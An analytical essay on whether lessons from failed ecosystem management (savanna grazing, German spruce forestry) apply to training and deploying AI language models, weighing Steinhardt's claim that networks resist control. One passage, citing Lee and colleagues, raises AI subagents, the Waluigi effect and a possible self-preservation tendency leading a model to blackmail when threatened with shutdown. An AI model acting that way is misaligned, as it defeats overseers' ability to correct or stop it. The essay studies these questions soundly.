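# Disanalogies between managing ecosystems and training AI systems

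## Ecosystem management and AI training in outline

Ecosystem management is deliberate action to bring an ecosystem to a chosen state or keep it there. A manager may cull deer, stock a river with hatchery fish, limit a catch, spray an insect or hold a lake at a fixed level. AI developers also want chosen behaviour from a system too complicated to specify part by part, so they train it by adjusting a very large set of numbers until its outputs look right. Attempts to control ecosystems have often failed, sometimes decades after they seemed to have worked, and some writers take that record as a warning about attempts to control AI. How far this warning applies depends on why those attempts failed and whether the same causes are present in AI.

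Professionals often use the term "ecosystem management" more narrowly. *Disturbance Regimes and the Historical Range of Variation in Terrestrial Ecosystems* (Keane, 2013) defines it as conserving major ecological services and restoring natural resources while meeting society's needs. *Moving Toward Ecosystem Management* (Wallace, Cortner and colleagues, 1996) describes a shift in attitudes from producing commodities towards the ecological condition of the land. The wider sense is more useful here because the best-known failures come from the older style of management, in which managers wanted a steady yield of timber, beef or fish.

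### Resilience, and how managers lose it

Resilience is the capacity of a system to absorb a disturbance and keep its basic structure and functions. *Adaptive Management, a Personal History* (Holling and Sundstrom, 2015) adds that a resilient system may change and reorganise as it does so. The Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling started this line of work with *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), which opens by contrasting ecosystems with an engineered device. The device does specific tasks under a narrow range of predictable conditions, so its owner mostly cares that it performs consistently.

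In a later essay, *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996), Holling distinguished two kinds of resilience. "Engineering resilience" measures how strongly a system resists being moved from its equilibrium and how fast it returns. "Ecological resilience" measures how large a disturbance the system can absorb before it shifts into a different regime, controlled by different processes. A manager can raise engineering resilience while ecological resilience falls, which Holling illustrates with an example of grazing in Africa.

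Wild herds in east and south Africa grazed the semiarid grasslands in intense bursts, with time for recovery in between. Two groups of grasses grew there together. One had deep roots and tolerated both grazing and drought. The other grew faster and fed animals better, but kept most of its mass above ground and did poorly in dry years. Periodic heavy grazing set back the productive grasses, which let the hardy ones grow. Ranchers then replaced this pattern with constant, moderate grazing by cattle. The productive grasses now outcompeted the hardy ones every year. The land yielded more for a while, but the hardy grasses dwindled, along with the soil and water they had held in place. Eventually a drought that the old mixture would have survived turned the grassland into shrubland. Such a change can be practically irreversible, because soils and water flows have changed too.

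Holling and the conservation biologist Gary Meffe generalized from cases like this one in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management* (1996). They used "command and control" to mean management that imposes a large degree of central control on a system to hold a chosen output steady. They list good hygiene, safe dwellings and stored crops among the benefits of control. In those cases, people can assume that the problem is well bounded, fairly simple and roughly linear in cause and effect. Trouble starts, they argue, when people apply the same assumption to the natural world, where none of this is true. Control narrows the system's natural range of variation. Output becomes steadier and often rises, but the system becomes less resilient, so a shock it could once have absorbed now produces a crisis.

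Early success in controlling an ecosystem can contribute to later damage. In the 1950s and 1960s, managers in eastern Canada sprayed insecticide against the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that strips conifers of their needles. The spraying kept trees alive, so the pulp industry built more mills. According to Holling, moderate infestation and partly protected foliage meanwhile spread evenly over larger and larger areas, which left the forest open to a worse outbreak than anyone had seen. Holling (1981) had already found the same pattern in forest fire control. According to Holling and Meffe, agencies that succeed at first also tend to drop research and monitoring in favour of efficient control, while the industries and towns that now depend on the steady output demand more of it.

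As a remedy, they propose a "Golden Rule" of natural resource management, which says managers should try to retain critical types and ranges of natural variation so that the system stays resilient. In practice this could mean letting some fires burn or letting grazing come in pulses, and accepting a less even yield.

Holling's thesis rests on failures that he had studied in depth, which cannot show how often such management fails. He did look for a counterexample, though, and found one in warm-blooded animals, which hold their body temperature within a narrow band and flourish. He reported that cold-blooded land animals survive a range of internal temperatures of about 40 degrees centigrade, cold-blooded aquatic animals about 30, and birds and mammals about 20. Tight regulation of temperature therefore did go with a loss of resilience to temperature change, as the thesis predicts, but it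 did not lead to collapse. Holling attributed this partly to the way the body regulates its temperature, through five overlapping mechanisms, none very efficient and all continually sensitive to the actual temperature. He had also come to think that managers could escape the pathology. In New Brunswick, a forest inventory in the late 1970s showed too little wood for the existing mills, and the crisis led to a new law and a more flexible regional policy.

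### Four paths, and a German forest

People who say "command and control fails" may have different failures in mind. Cox (2016), in *The Pathology of Command and Control*, tried to separate the causal claims behind the phrase by combining Holling and Meffe's paper with works by James Scott and James Acheson. He found four paths. The enabling path covers the conditions that let a "technical fix" go ahead at all. On the panacea path, applying one fix everywhere leads to a poor fit with local conditions. On the suppression path, control removes functions that the system needed. On the lock-in path, managers respond to the damage with more of the same.

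German scientific forestry illustrates all of them. The political scientist James Scott describes it in *Seeing Like a State* (1998, reissued 2020).

Officials in late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony faced a growing shortage of wood and wanted predictable revenue from their forests. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann had assistants walk side by side through a surveyed plot with boxes of nails in five colours, one for each size class, and tag every tree. Counting the leftover nails gave an inventory of the plot, which was then used to estimate the whole forest. Mathematicians calculated the timber in a standard tree, the *Normalbaum*, and compiled tables of growth and yield. The case meets most of Cox's enabling conditions: a poorly understood system, a central authority, a new profession with a method to offer, and confidence in planning. Local people had little power to object. The tables omitted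 the grazing, fodder and medicines that peasants got from the forest.

After measuring the forest, the foresters began to make it resemble their tables by clearing underbrush, reducing the number of species and planting trees of the same age in straight rows. The hardy, fast-growing Norway spruce became the standard commercial tree. Foresters applied the system to most large German forests during the nineteenth century, and it then spread to France, the United States and British India. Applying one system so widely is panacea thinking in Cox's sense, and even within Germany the system suited some sites poorly. Scott quotes Richard Plochmann's observation that trees in pure stands outside their natural habitat grow weaker and resist their enemies less well.

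The suppression path accounts for most of the damage. Foresters removed dead trees, fallen branches and undergrowth because these got in the way, which also drove out insects, birds and mammals that helped to build soil. Trees in even-aged stands fell together in storms, and pests that specialised in spruce had plenty of food. The first crop was still a great success, seemingly because it drew on soil that the old mixed forest had built up. Since a single crop could take eighty years to mature, the decline became plain only after foresters had planted the second. Scott quotes an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce.

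Profits from the first crop had been so large that few people tried to return to mixed forest. Because of this lock-in, foresters treated the problems caused by planting only one kind of conifer but kept the single-species forest. Under what they called "forest hygiene", they put up nesting boxes to replace hollow trees, raised ant colonies that schoolchildren tended, and reintroduced several species of spider.

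Scott's story warrants some caution, because he calls it a parable and uses it mainly to introduce an argument about states. He also grants that storms, pests and woodcutting neighbours kept the plan from being fully carried out, and foresters were already arguing about monoculture by the 1880s. More recent evidence is suggestive, but monoculture is not the only possible cause. Gabriel Popkin, in a *Science* feature excerpted in Organikos' *The New Forestry In Germany* (2022), describes a huge dieback of German trees, including a spruce-covered hillside that went from green to bare within four years, and names climate change as the trigger. Holling and Meffe would expect a uniform forest to succumb to a new kind of shock, but a severe enough climate shock might have killed a mixed forest too.

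Cox himself has reservations about the theory. He notes a credible alternative to the suppression path, in which pursuing one goal can protect everything the goal depends on. Much of the US Endangered Species Act works this way, since managers who protect one species generally have to protect its habitat. He also denies that the theory supports abandoning control, because all governance involves some control and a resource that nobody governs is prone to overuse. He considers it an open question how much control to use, and of what kind. Moving control to local communities doesn't guarantee a solution, since they too can settle for treating symptoms.

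### How developers make and use a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses its weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. Training a model means changing its weights, which determine what it does with a given input.

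Most leading companies publish little about how they train their models. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, publishes nearly everything, and its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a usable timetable for training a model with 32 billion weights. The model is small compared with the leading commercial systems, but the broad sequence of stages is common.

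Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. The weights start as random numbers. Developers feed the model a batch of text, compare its predictions with the tokens that came next, and apply gradient descent, a method that changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Then they repeat this with the next batch. The main run for Olmo 3 covered 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. At 8 million tokens a batch, that is nearly 700,000 updates to the weights. Two shorter stages followed, one on material chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, the other on long documents. The three stages together took about 47 days.

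The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet good at following instructions. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. Ettinger and colleagues used examples of good responses, many with the reasoning written out, and then pairs of better and worse responses to teach the model to favour the better ones.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task instead of imitating example answers. A program or another model scores the attempts, and an update to the weights makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For a mathematics problem, the score may record only whether the final answer is correct. The developer chooses what earns a reward, and the reward strengthens behaviour that the model produced in its own attempts.

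These later stages took about nine days. The team explains that the theory of these stages, especially of reinforcement learning, is less developed, so they have to find good settings by trial and error. For example, they ran fine-tuning with four different learning rates (the size of each adjustment) and compared the results. They put the cost of the whole process, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model, at $2.75 million. It took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips, whereas a Saxon forester could wait eighty years to see how one planting turned out.

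Throughout training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. The institute released more than 500 of them with *OLMo* (2024), at intervals of 1,000 steps, and thousands with *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). Checkpoints let a team resume after a crash, compare earlier and later versions of a model, or extend a promising run. After the first release of Olmo 3, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days and published the result as a new version.

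Deployment begins when a developer puts the finished weights on servers, or publishes them, and people start to use the model. The weights normally stay fixed from then on, but the input text changes. The same weights can process different text for a great many users at once.

An AI agent is a model run in a loop with software that carries out its requests to use tools, for example to search the web or run code. The software adds each result to the text, and the model continues from there, perhaps for hundreds of steps. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 to write such requests, a skill developers call function calling. Depending on its tools, an agent can edit files, send messages or start further agents. An agent population is a set of agents that run at the same time and can affect one another or how many of them are running. Even if each member's developer tested its weights carefully,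 no developer chose all the inputs that the members give each other.

### The two claims

One claim is that forests and neural networks differ too much for the lessons of ecosystem management to apply to AI. People build AI systems, whereas no manager built a savanna. Developers can inspect every weight and return to a saved copy when a change goes wrong. Gradient descent also lets them adjust all the weights at once, and ecosystem managers have no comparable tool. This claim is a reply to people such as the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who has compared neural networks with ecosystems to argue that neural networks will be hard to control. The reply works only if these differences bear on why control of ecosystems failed. If ranchers and foresters failed because their tools were crude and they could not see what they were losing, developers' better tools and ability to inspect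 their systems are a real answer. But if they failed because they got exactly the steady output they asked for, at the expense of things they had not thought to measure, more powerful tools might only lead developers to the same failure sooner.

The opposing claim is that the lesson of ecosystem management applies once a model is deployed, whether or not it applies during training. A developer can reset the model, but not the customers, competitors and other agents that have adjusted to it. On this view, the running agents and the society that uses them together resemble an ecosystem, and controlling the weights of one model may give a developer little influence over that larger system.

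## The argument from ecosystems to AI and whether a neural network is the same kind of system

Jacob Steinhardt made the case for applying the lesson of ecosystems to AI in *Complex Systems are Hard to Control* (2023). Building a system such as ChatGPT is an engineering task, so people tend to approach its safety as engineers would, by making parts reliable, keeping them separate and adding backups. Steinhardt thinks this misses something, because a neural network is also a complex adaptive system, meaning a system of many interacting parts that adapt to their surroundings and to one another. His other examples of such systems include firms, financial markets, pathogens, brains and ecosystems. In outline, the argument is:

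1. When people try to control a complex adaptive system in a straightforward way, it tends to resist or to respond in ways they did not predict.
2. Deep neural networks are complex adaptive systems.
3. So developers should expect the same trouble with neural networks, and the usual methods of engineering will not be enough to prevent it.

Steinhardt gives two reasons for the first premise. One is emergence, which means that the behaviour of the whole system can't easily be reduced to that of its parts. The other is feedback, which means that the parts keep influencing one another. For example, a city builds a highway to relieve congestion, but the road attracts new drivers and traffic gets worse. If the city closes a street instead, the cars move to nearby streets. Steinhardt adds that these systems often acquire goals that none of their parts has. An ant colony finds food and defends itself,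 although each ant follows simple rules. He argues that self-preservation and growth are recurring goals, and most organisations pursue both.

The essay's only ecological evidence is a few generic sentences about an unnamed park, where a predator brought in to reduce an invasive species also eats native species. According to a note at the end, GPT-4 produced the examples and the reasons why such systems are hard to control, and Steinhardt edited and sometimes expanded them. The park example may still be typical of real cases, but it provides little support for the argument. The cases that Holling and Meffe used would be a better starting point for defending the first premise from ecology.

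Those cases support a somewhat different premise, though. The African grassland and the German forest produced more beef and timber for years without resisting their managers, but lost resilience in the process. Steinhardt is mostly worried about the opposite, a system that is too resilient and keeps its bad behaviour however developers try to correct it. He counts redundancy as an obstacle, because when several parts do the same job, changing one of them achieves little. Holling, by contrast, thought overlapping mechanisms helped keep warm-blooded animals alive under tight control. "Ecosystems are hard to control" can therefore mean that they resist control or that they respond to it and later collapse, and a difference between ecosystems and AI might matter for one of these meanings and not the other.

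One reader's first objection, in a comment under the essay, was that the thesis is weakly circular, because people partly define complexity by how hard a system is to understand, and a system that is hard to understand will naturally be hard to control. Steinhardt's definition avoids this problem, since it mentions only interacting parts that adapt. His choice of examples avoids it less easily, because all of them are failures, and a list of failures would look the same whether attempts to manage complex systems fail nearly always or only occasionally.

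The reader also objected that most of the examples stop after one attempt at control. Because these systems contain feedback, a determined manager should learn something from each attempt that helps with the next. This is a good objection to the park example but a weaker one to the spruce budworm example, where managers sprayed repeatedly and the trees they saved looked like proof that spraying worked.

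The reader made a similar complaint about Steinhardt's treatment of modularity. Steinhardt observes that the branches of the US government found ways to extend their power despite the separation of powers, but the reader pointed out that he never asks whether more would have gone wrong without that separation. Control that partly fails may still be much better than none, as Cox also thought about natural resources.

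A less convincing objection was that systems like GPT-4 must be fairly easy to control, because GPT-4 wrote good parts of the essay on request. Steinhardt doesn't deny that models carry out ordinary tasks. He says resistance to change and emergent goals are "not yet commonplace" in deep networks, but predicts they will arise later.

### When a difference defeats an analogy

An argument by analogy applies a conclusion about a case people know something about, the source, to another case, the target. Ecosystems and neural networks differ in countless ways, so merely listing differences doesn't show that an analogy between them fails. Counting similarities doesn't settle the question either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, has the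 same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but the shared logical properties give no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do too.

In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed two requirements for an argument by analogy. First, the features that the source shares with the target must be causally connected, within the source, to the further feature that someone wants to infer. Second, the essential properties and causal relations of the source must not be known to be missing from the target. Physicists once modeled heat conduction as the flow of a fluid. Conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow, so on Hesse's account the analogy became unacceptable once physicists discovered that heat is not conserved.

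Hesse did not define "essential", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that which differences are essential depends on the argument. For example, a square has the largest area of any rectangle with a given perimeter, and it is reasonable to guess from this that a cube has the largest volume of any box with a given surface area, even though rectangles and boxes differ in their number of dimensions. Paul Bartha's account (2010) addresses this by starting from the argument. The person who offers the analogy must first state exactly what connects the known features to the conclusion in the source, which Bartha calls the prior association. For the rectangle, this is a particular proof. The features that the proof relies on are the critical ones, and the analogy fails if the target is known to lack any of them. Other differences do not defeat the analogy, however large they are.

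For ecosystem management, the prior association is the causal story of each failure. In the savanna, the critical features include two competing groups of grasses, a manager who evened out the variation in grazing that had kept both alive, and ranchers who weren't measuring what the hardy grasses contributed. The facts that grass is alive and that nobody designed it matter to this story only so far as they explain the competition or the ranchers' ignorance.

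Competition between species mattered less in the German forest, where much of the harm came from what foresters removed and from the uniformity of what they planted. A network whose parts never compete would lack a critical feature of the savanna case, but it could still share the critical features of the forest case.

People sometimes use an analogy only to show that an idea deserves investigation, and Steinhardt's works well for that purpose. But he also says he expects these problems to arise in neural networks. To support that prediction, he has to show that the causes are present there too.

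### Three possible targets

Steinhardt's essay moves between three different things that a developer might find hard to control.

The first is a single model in training. He has this in mind when he says the interacting components are the network's weights and layers. The developer is the manager and acts mainly by changing the weights.

He recommends a diversity of models among deployed agents, so that some might act to stop another that had acquired unwanted goals. The interacting parts here are whole agents. He concedes that a mixture of goals could also make things worse, because competition among the AI systems might produce a harmful goal for the group.

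The third target is AI together with the society that uses it. This system includes people and companies who change their behavior in response to a model, for instance by looking for ways around its safeguards.

A difference can be decisive for one of these targets and irrelevant to the others. For example, the objection that developers engineer AI systems applies mainly to a model in training, because no company engineers the public, and a population may contain agents from companies that have never coordinated.

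A neural network in training fits the careful definition of a complex system that the philosopher James Ladyman and the physicist Karoline Wiesner have proposed. Such a system has many interacting elements, no central control over them, feedback between earlier and later interactions, and some exchange with the outside. It must also show at least one typical product of these conditions, such as robustness or self-organisation. A large network has hundreds of thousands of artificial neurons or more, joined by far more weights, and it takes in data from outside throughout training. The finished network is usually robust, since deleting a few neurons rarely ruins it.

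The lack of central control shows up in the rule for changing a weight. Suppose a weight *w* connects neuron *i* to neuron *j*. When the network processes an example, neuron *i* sends a signal *a* forward to neuron *j*. The training software then works backwards from the error and computes a number *d* for neuron *j*, which measures how the error would change if the input to that neuron changed. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is simply

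∂(error)/∂*w* = *a* × *d*

and gradient descent adjusts *w* accordingly. This calculation uses only what passes between the two neurons. It does not need to know how any of the other weights are about to change.

So Steinhardt's second premise is true of a model in training, at least on this definition. It is less clearly true of a deployed model with fixed weights, because the connections between its parts no longer change. But a system can fit the definition without resisting control. A beehive fits it, and although the hive has no central controller, each bee's own reaction to heat helps cool the hive. Whether a complex system will resist control probably depends on whether its parts have something to gain by doing so, and neural networks and ecosystems differ greatly in this respect.

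### An engineered system without rival parts

Developers choose a model's architecture (the plan of its neurons and connections), its training data and its objective, whereas a ranger who takes over a savanna inherits its species and their relations to each other. Developers' choices can rest on an understanding of why a design works. *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, gives the example of residual connections, which let signals skip some of a network's layers. Very deep networks had been hard to train because the slope of the error changed too abruptly. Residual connections made it change more gradually, which explained why the new design worked better.

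The more important difference is that every species in an ecosystem is under its own selection. Spraying a field breeds resistance, because the few insects that survive the poison leave offspring that tend to survive it too. Steinhardt uses the parallel case of pathogens that become resistant to a drug. Ordinary training has no counterpart to this, because a weight has no offspring and gains nothing by staying as it is. The number *d* in the formula above comes from the same measured error for every weight in the network, and the developer has chosen how to measure that error.

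The weights of a neural network do not reproduce on their own as insects and bacteria do, and such reproduction is a critical feature of several ecological failures. If it is why attempts to control insects and bacteria fail, those failures give no reason to expect a network's weights to resist a developer.

The point that people build AI systems is much weaker, because people also built the German forest. It was about as engineered as a forest can be, and it failed partly for that reason.

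Steinhardt raises the disanalogy himself near the end of the essay. He grants that someone might expect less goal-directed behaviour from deep networks than from other complex adaptive systems, because neurons are not adaptive agents, whereas animals, pathogens and firms are. He calls this only a partial disanalogy and gives two replies. His first reply is that a model, once in use, forms feedback loops with users, other AI systems and the internet, all of which can adapt. That is true, but it applies to the other two targets rather than to the model in training. His second reply is that there are levels of organisation between a neuron and the whole network, and a group of neurons spread across the network could acquire a kind of agency and a tendency to preserve itself.

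Steinhardt supports this second reply with another analogy. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder generate reasons why they must give in to a compulsion and resist treatment that would remove it. He interprets the compulsion as a subnetwork of the brain that has agency and self-preservation, and infers that similar subagents may arise in artificial networks. By Bartha's test, he would need to say what causes such subnetworks in brains and whether training supplies the same cause. He does not, so the comparison makes subagents conceivable but doesn't establish how likely they are.

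### Evidence for subagents

Reasoning models offer some evidence of plurality inside a single model. These are language models trained, usually with reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning that two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote for 8,262 problems with the output of ordinary models built from the same base. Another language model marked where the text contained questions followed by answers, shifts in perspective, conflicts between views or reconciliations of them. Its judgements agreed substantially with those of a human rater.

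The reasoning models did this far more often. After adjusting for the problem and the length of the text, Kim and colleagues found that the share of traces containing questions and answers was about 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for its ordinary counterpart. For QwQ-32B the gap was 46 points, and open conflict between perspectives was 29 points more common. On a difficult chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1's trace contained repeated objections to its earlier steps, while the ordinary model produced a wrong answer without any such objections.

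The experiment most relevant to Steinhardt's argument started from models without this training. The researchers rewarded the models only for correct answers in the right format, but self-questioning and changes of perspective still became more frequent. A developer who chose that reward would have ended up with a structure that was not part of the reward.

This is emergence in Steinhardt's sense, but it doesn't amount to what he calls subagents. The "perspectives" are voices in a text, and the study measured how they relate to accuracy. It did not test whether any of them persists from one problem to the next or acts to preserve itself. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), a later essay that builds on this research, describes "microsocieties" both inside and between reasoning models. The two should be kept apart when discussing control, because all the voices in one model's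 reasoning come from one set of weights, and a developer who updates the weights can change all of them at once. Separate agents may run on different weights owned by different companies.

A mathematical approach comes from Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent an agent by the probabilities it gives to possible outcomes, such as the next token, and treat the logarithm of each probability as the value the agent places on that outcome. Several subagents combine into one agent by a weighted product:

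P(*o*) ∝ P₁(*o*)^β₁ × P₂(*o*)^β₂ × …

Here P₁ and P₂ are the subagents' probabilities for an outcome *o*, and β₁ and β₂ are their shares of influence, which add up to one. Lee and colleagues prove that any agent that assigns every outcome a nonzero probability can be split into any number of distinct subagents.

That theorem is too general to count as evidence that networks contain subagents, because it also applies to a spinner, which nobody would say contains agents. If a spinner lands on red half the time and on blue and green a quarter of the time each, its probabilities are exactly what results from pooling two "subagents" with equal influence, one that gives red two thirds and the other colours a sixth each, and another that gives every colour a third.

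Lee and colleagues also consider a stricter condition, under which every subagent does better by its own standard in the combination than alone. This is impossible with only two outcomes but possible with three or more, although some sets of subagents remain incompatible whatever their shares of influence.

One of their results does describe something like a system that resists change. Some users of language models report that training a model to be friendly makes it easier to bring out a hostile character, which they call the Waluigi effect after a villain in Nintendo's games. In the formal model, suppose a developer gives a friendly component more influence while the overall probabilities stay close to what they were. If the increase is large enough relative to the overall change allowed, some opposed component must also gain influence, unless other friendly components lose influence.

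But the result depends on holding the overall behaviour nearly fixed, so something has to offset the push. Training that can change the overall behaviour need not have this effect. Lee and colleagues also say that their components need not correspond to any circuit or persona that a researcher could find in a trained model.

Neither study demonstrates the self-preserving subnetwork that Steinhardt's reply depends on. A model without such rival parts would lack one important cause of resistance to correction, but it could still resist for other reasons. Lee and colleagues suggest that a language model may encode a tendency towards self-preservation, which could lead to blackmail when someone threatens to shut it down. That tendency would belong to the model as a whole, and gradient descent might have produced it while working as designed.

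### Grown or built

Many people in AI would deny that developers engineer models in the usual sense. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligent AI made with present methods would kill everyone. Their second chapter is titled "Grown, Not Crafted". Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* quotes the chapter's main passage, in which they write that engineers failed to craft an intelligent mind but later succeeded in growing one, because computers had become powerful enough for gradient descent to produce AIs without anyone having to understand the thinking inside. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares compared the process to growing an organism and said that the resulting systems do things nobody asked for.

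Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, is far more hopeful about AI, but he describes training in nearly the same way. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he repeats his colleague Chris Olah's saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". A delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because somebody programmed it to, but when a language model summarises a document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another. Amodei compares developers to gardeners who choose the species of a plant, provide light and water, and put up a trellis. The gardeners decide roughly where the plant grows but cannot predict its exact shape. Similarly, AI developers choose the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the mechanisms inside the model develop from these.

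This seems right as a description, and it somewhat weakens the claim that AI is engineered. Unlike a bridge designer, who knows what each beam is for, developers have no list of what each weight in a model is for, so they cannot rely on a plan to work out which changes are safe.

Developers may have considerable control over what a model does even if they don't understand how it works inside. People grew wheat and bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was, and mostly got the crops and animals they wanted. In a footnote, Amodei lists economies, snowflakes and brains among the systems that people understand, and sometimes control, at the level of principles but not in detail. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* adds the example of markets. No individual fully understands or controls a market, but prices still direct resources to where people value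 them most.

Breeding is probably a better comparison for training than managing a wild ecosystem is, since a breeder also repeatedly applies a chosen criterion. In *The Standard Analogy*, the optimist, Simplicia, points to loyal dogs and meaty livestock as successes of breeding, and the pessimist, Doomimir, answers with cases that went wrong. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects ate each other's larvae instead of breeding less. In both cases the selection worked, but it favoured whatever raised the score most easily, not what the breeder had in mind.

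Simplicia accepts these examples and says they surprise only a breeder who hasn't thought carefully about the pressure they are applying. She adds that developers can supervise far more closely than nature or any farmer, because they can train on billions of examples of exactly the output they want. Doomimir replies that a model trained to seem good will of course seem good. So they agree that training does not simply copy the developer's intention into the model. They disagree about whether developers can work out in advance what training will produce, and calling the model "grown" does not settle that.

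Some critics think the book relies too heavily on the idea that AI is grown. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, observes that growing is a contingent feature of present methods, and that Yudkowsky's basic story was already in place in 2008, when he imagined a very different technology. She asks, in effect, why the book devotes a chapter to growing if the danger doesn't depend on how developers make AI. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain more generally that the book relies on parables and analogies where it should offer evidence. Both criticisms concern the prediction that everyone will die. The comparison with ecosystem management is more modest and is about systems as developers make them now, so contingent features of present methods are its proper subject.

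Understanding AI accepts the book's point that people cannot fully predict or control what they grow, but uses it to dispute the rest of the book. It argues that if living things and societies are too complex for anyone to predict, a superintelligent AI could not predict them either, so it could not design new organisms or steer elections at will. This may well limit what an AI could do to the world, but it gives developers no additional control over the AI.

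The comparison with growing things also depends on the stage of training. Pretraining starts from random weights, so there is no earlier working system whose unnoticed functions developers could remove by mistake. Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already acquired many abilities and habits from its training text, most of which nobody has listed, and adjusts the weights to improve the few that the developer measures. The developer may lose some of the others in the process, much as the Saxon foresters lost things missing from their tables even though they could plant whatever they liked.

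## What ecosystem managers can observe and change

The Saxon foresters could clear a hillside and replant it, which is more control than most ecosystem managers have. A park service or fisheries agency can usually change only a few things to alter how an ecosystem behaves.

| Lever | Reach | Delay | Common side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a species | One species, most easily on an island or inside a fence | Animals die within days or months; other species respond over years | Its prey or rivals may multiply, and poison may kill other animals |
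| Introducing a species or a disease | As far as it can spread | Years to decades | It may harm species other than the target |
| Limiting a harvest | One exploited population, where somebody enforces the limit | Often several years | People lose income and may turn to other species |
| Lighting or suppressing fires | Every plant and animal in the area | Burning acts at once; unburnt fuel builds up over decades | Smoke, escaped fires, and worse fires after long suppression |
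| Raising or lowering water | A lake, a wetland or the river below a dam | Flow changes within hours, wetland plants over years | Dams trap sediment and block migrating fish |
| Adding or cutting nutrients | A lake or field and the waters it drains into | Algae can respond within weeks; a polluted lake may take decades to clear | Algal blooms use up oxygen, and old mud keeps releasing nutrients |

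These levers change a species' numbers or its living conditions. None of them sets how much a fox relies on rabbits or how badly one grass shades another, though these relations largely determine what happens next. Fire, water and nutrients are especially imprecise because they act on many species at once. Managers also have to estimate most populations from samples, so they often intervene without knowing exactly how large the affected populations are.

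Of the changes managers can make, introducing a species can reach the furthest, because the species spreads on its own. In 1951, people brought domestic cats to a research station on the Kerguelen Islands, in the southern Indian Ocean, to control rats, mice and rabbits. According to *Analyzing the proximity to cover in a landscape of fear*, cats are now widespread on the main island, and rabbits are still widespread throughout the archipelago.

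The effects of an introduction can also come late. In *Do globally increasing invasion rates threaten ecosystem sustainability?*, Ricciardi (2026) argues that an introduced species that is harmless at first can become disruptive long after it has settled, when conditions around it change. He also cites an analysis of 17 large freshwater and marine ecosystems, in which ecosystems with more invaders were more likely to have at least one that severely damaged a native population. His evidence covers invasions in general, so it doesn't show how often planned introductions go wrong.

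### Why the direction of an effect can be uncertain

A press perturbation is a change that someone makes to an ecosystem and then maintains, such as culling deer every year or permanently removing a predator. Ives, Carpenter and Dennis (1999) explain in *Community interaction webs and zooplankton responses to planktivory manipulations* that a press may directly change how fast a species' population grows, and may also affect the species indirectly through other species in its community. Removing a predator, for instance, directly helps its prey, but may also affect that prey indirectly by helping a rival.

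In 1988, the ecologist Peter Yodzis examined how well anyone could predict the long-run result of a press from the direct interactions between species. He assumed that ecologists knew the strength of each interaction only to within a factor of about ten. With that much uncertainty, they could not reliably predict whether a given species would end up more or less common.

A small model shows how this can happen. Two prey species compete with each other, and both are food for a predator that a manager holds at level *P*. Let *N*₁ and *N*₂ be the sizes of the two prey populations, on a scale where each would settle at 1 if it lived alone. Let *a* be the strength of competition between them, and let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the harm that each unit of predator does to prey 1 and prey 2. The populations stop changing when

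*N*₁ = 1 − *a* *N*₂ − *c*₁ *P*

*N*₂ = 1 − *a* *N*₁ − *c*₂ *P*

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

*N*₁ = 1/(1 + *a*) + *P* × (*a* *c*₂ − *c*₁)/(1 − *a*²)

The last fraction is the change in prey 1 per unit of predator. In it, *c*₁ is the direct harm, and *a* *c*₂ is an indirect benefit to prey 1 because the predator also eats its competitor.

Suppose *a* is 0.5 and *c*₁ is 0.2. If *c*₂ is 0.3, the fraction is (0.15 − 0.2)/0.75, or about −0.067. The predator lowers the number of prey 1, so removing it helps prey 1. If *c*₂ is 0.5, the fraction is (0.25 − 0.2)/0.75, or about +0.067, and removing the predator harms prey 1. The predator eats prey 1 at the same rate in both cases, and only its predation on the other species differs. The effect changes sign when *c*₂ passes 0.4. A field team that measured *c*₂ as 0.4, give or take 0.1, could not tell whether removing the predator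 would help or harm prey 1, and Yodzis assumed much larger errors.

Waiting to see what happens may not help much either. In the second case, with *P* equal to 1, prey 1 starts at about 0.73 and prey 2 at only 0.13. After the predator is removed, prey 1 increases at first, because nothing eats it and its competitor is still scarce. Then prey 2 multiplies, and prey 1 falls to about 0.67, below its starting level. Researchers who stopped measuring early would conclude that the removal had helped prey 1. Yodzis likewise warned that short-term observations are a poor guide to the long-term effects of a press.

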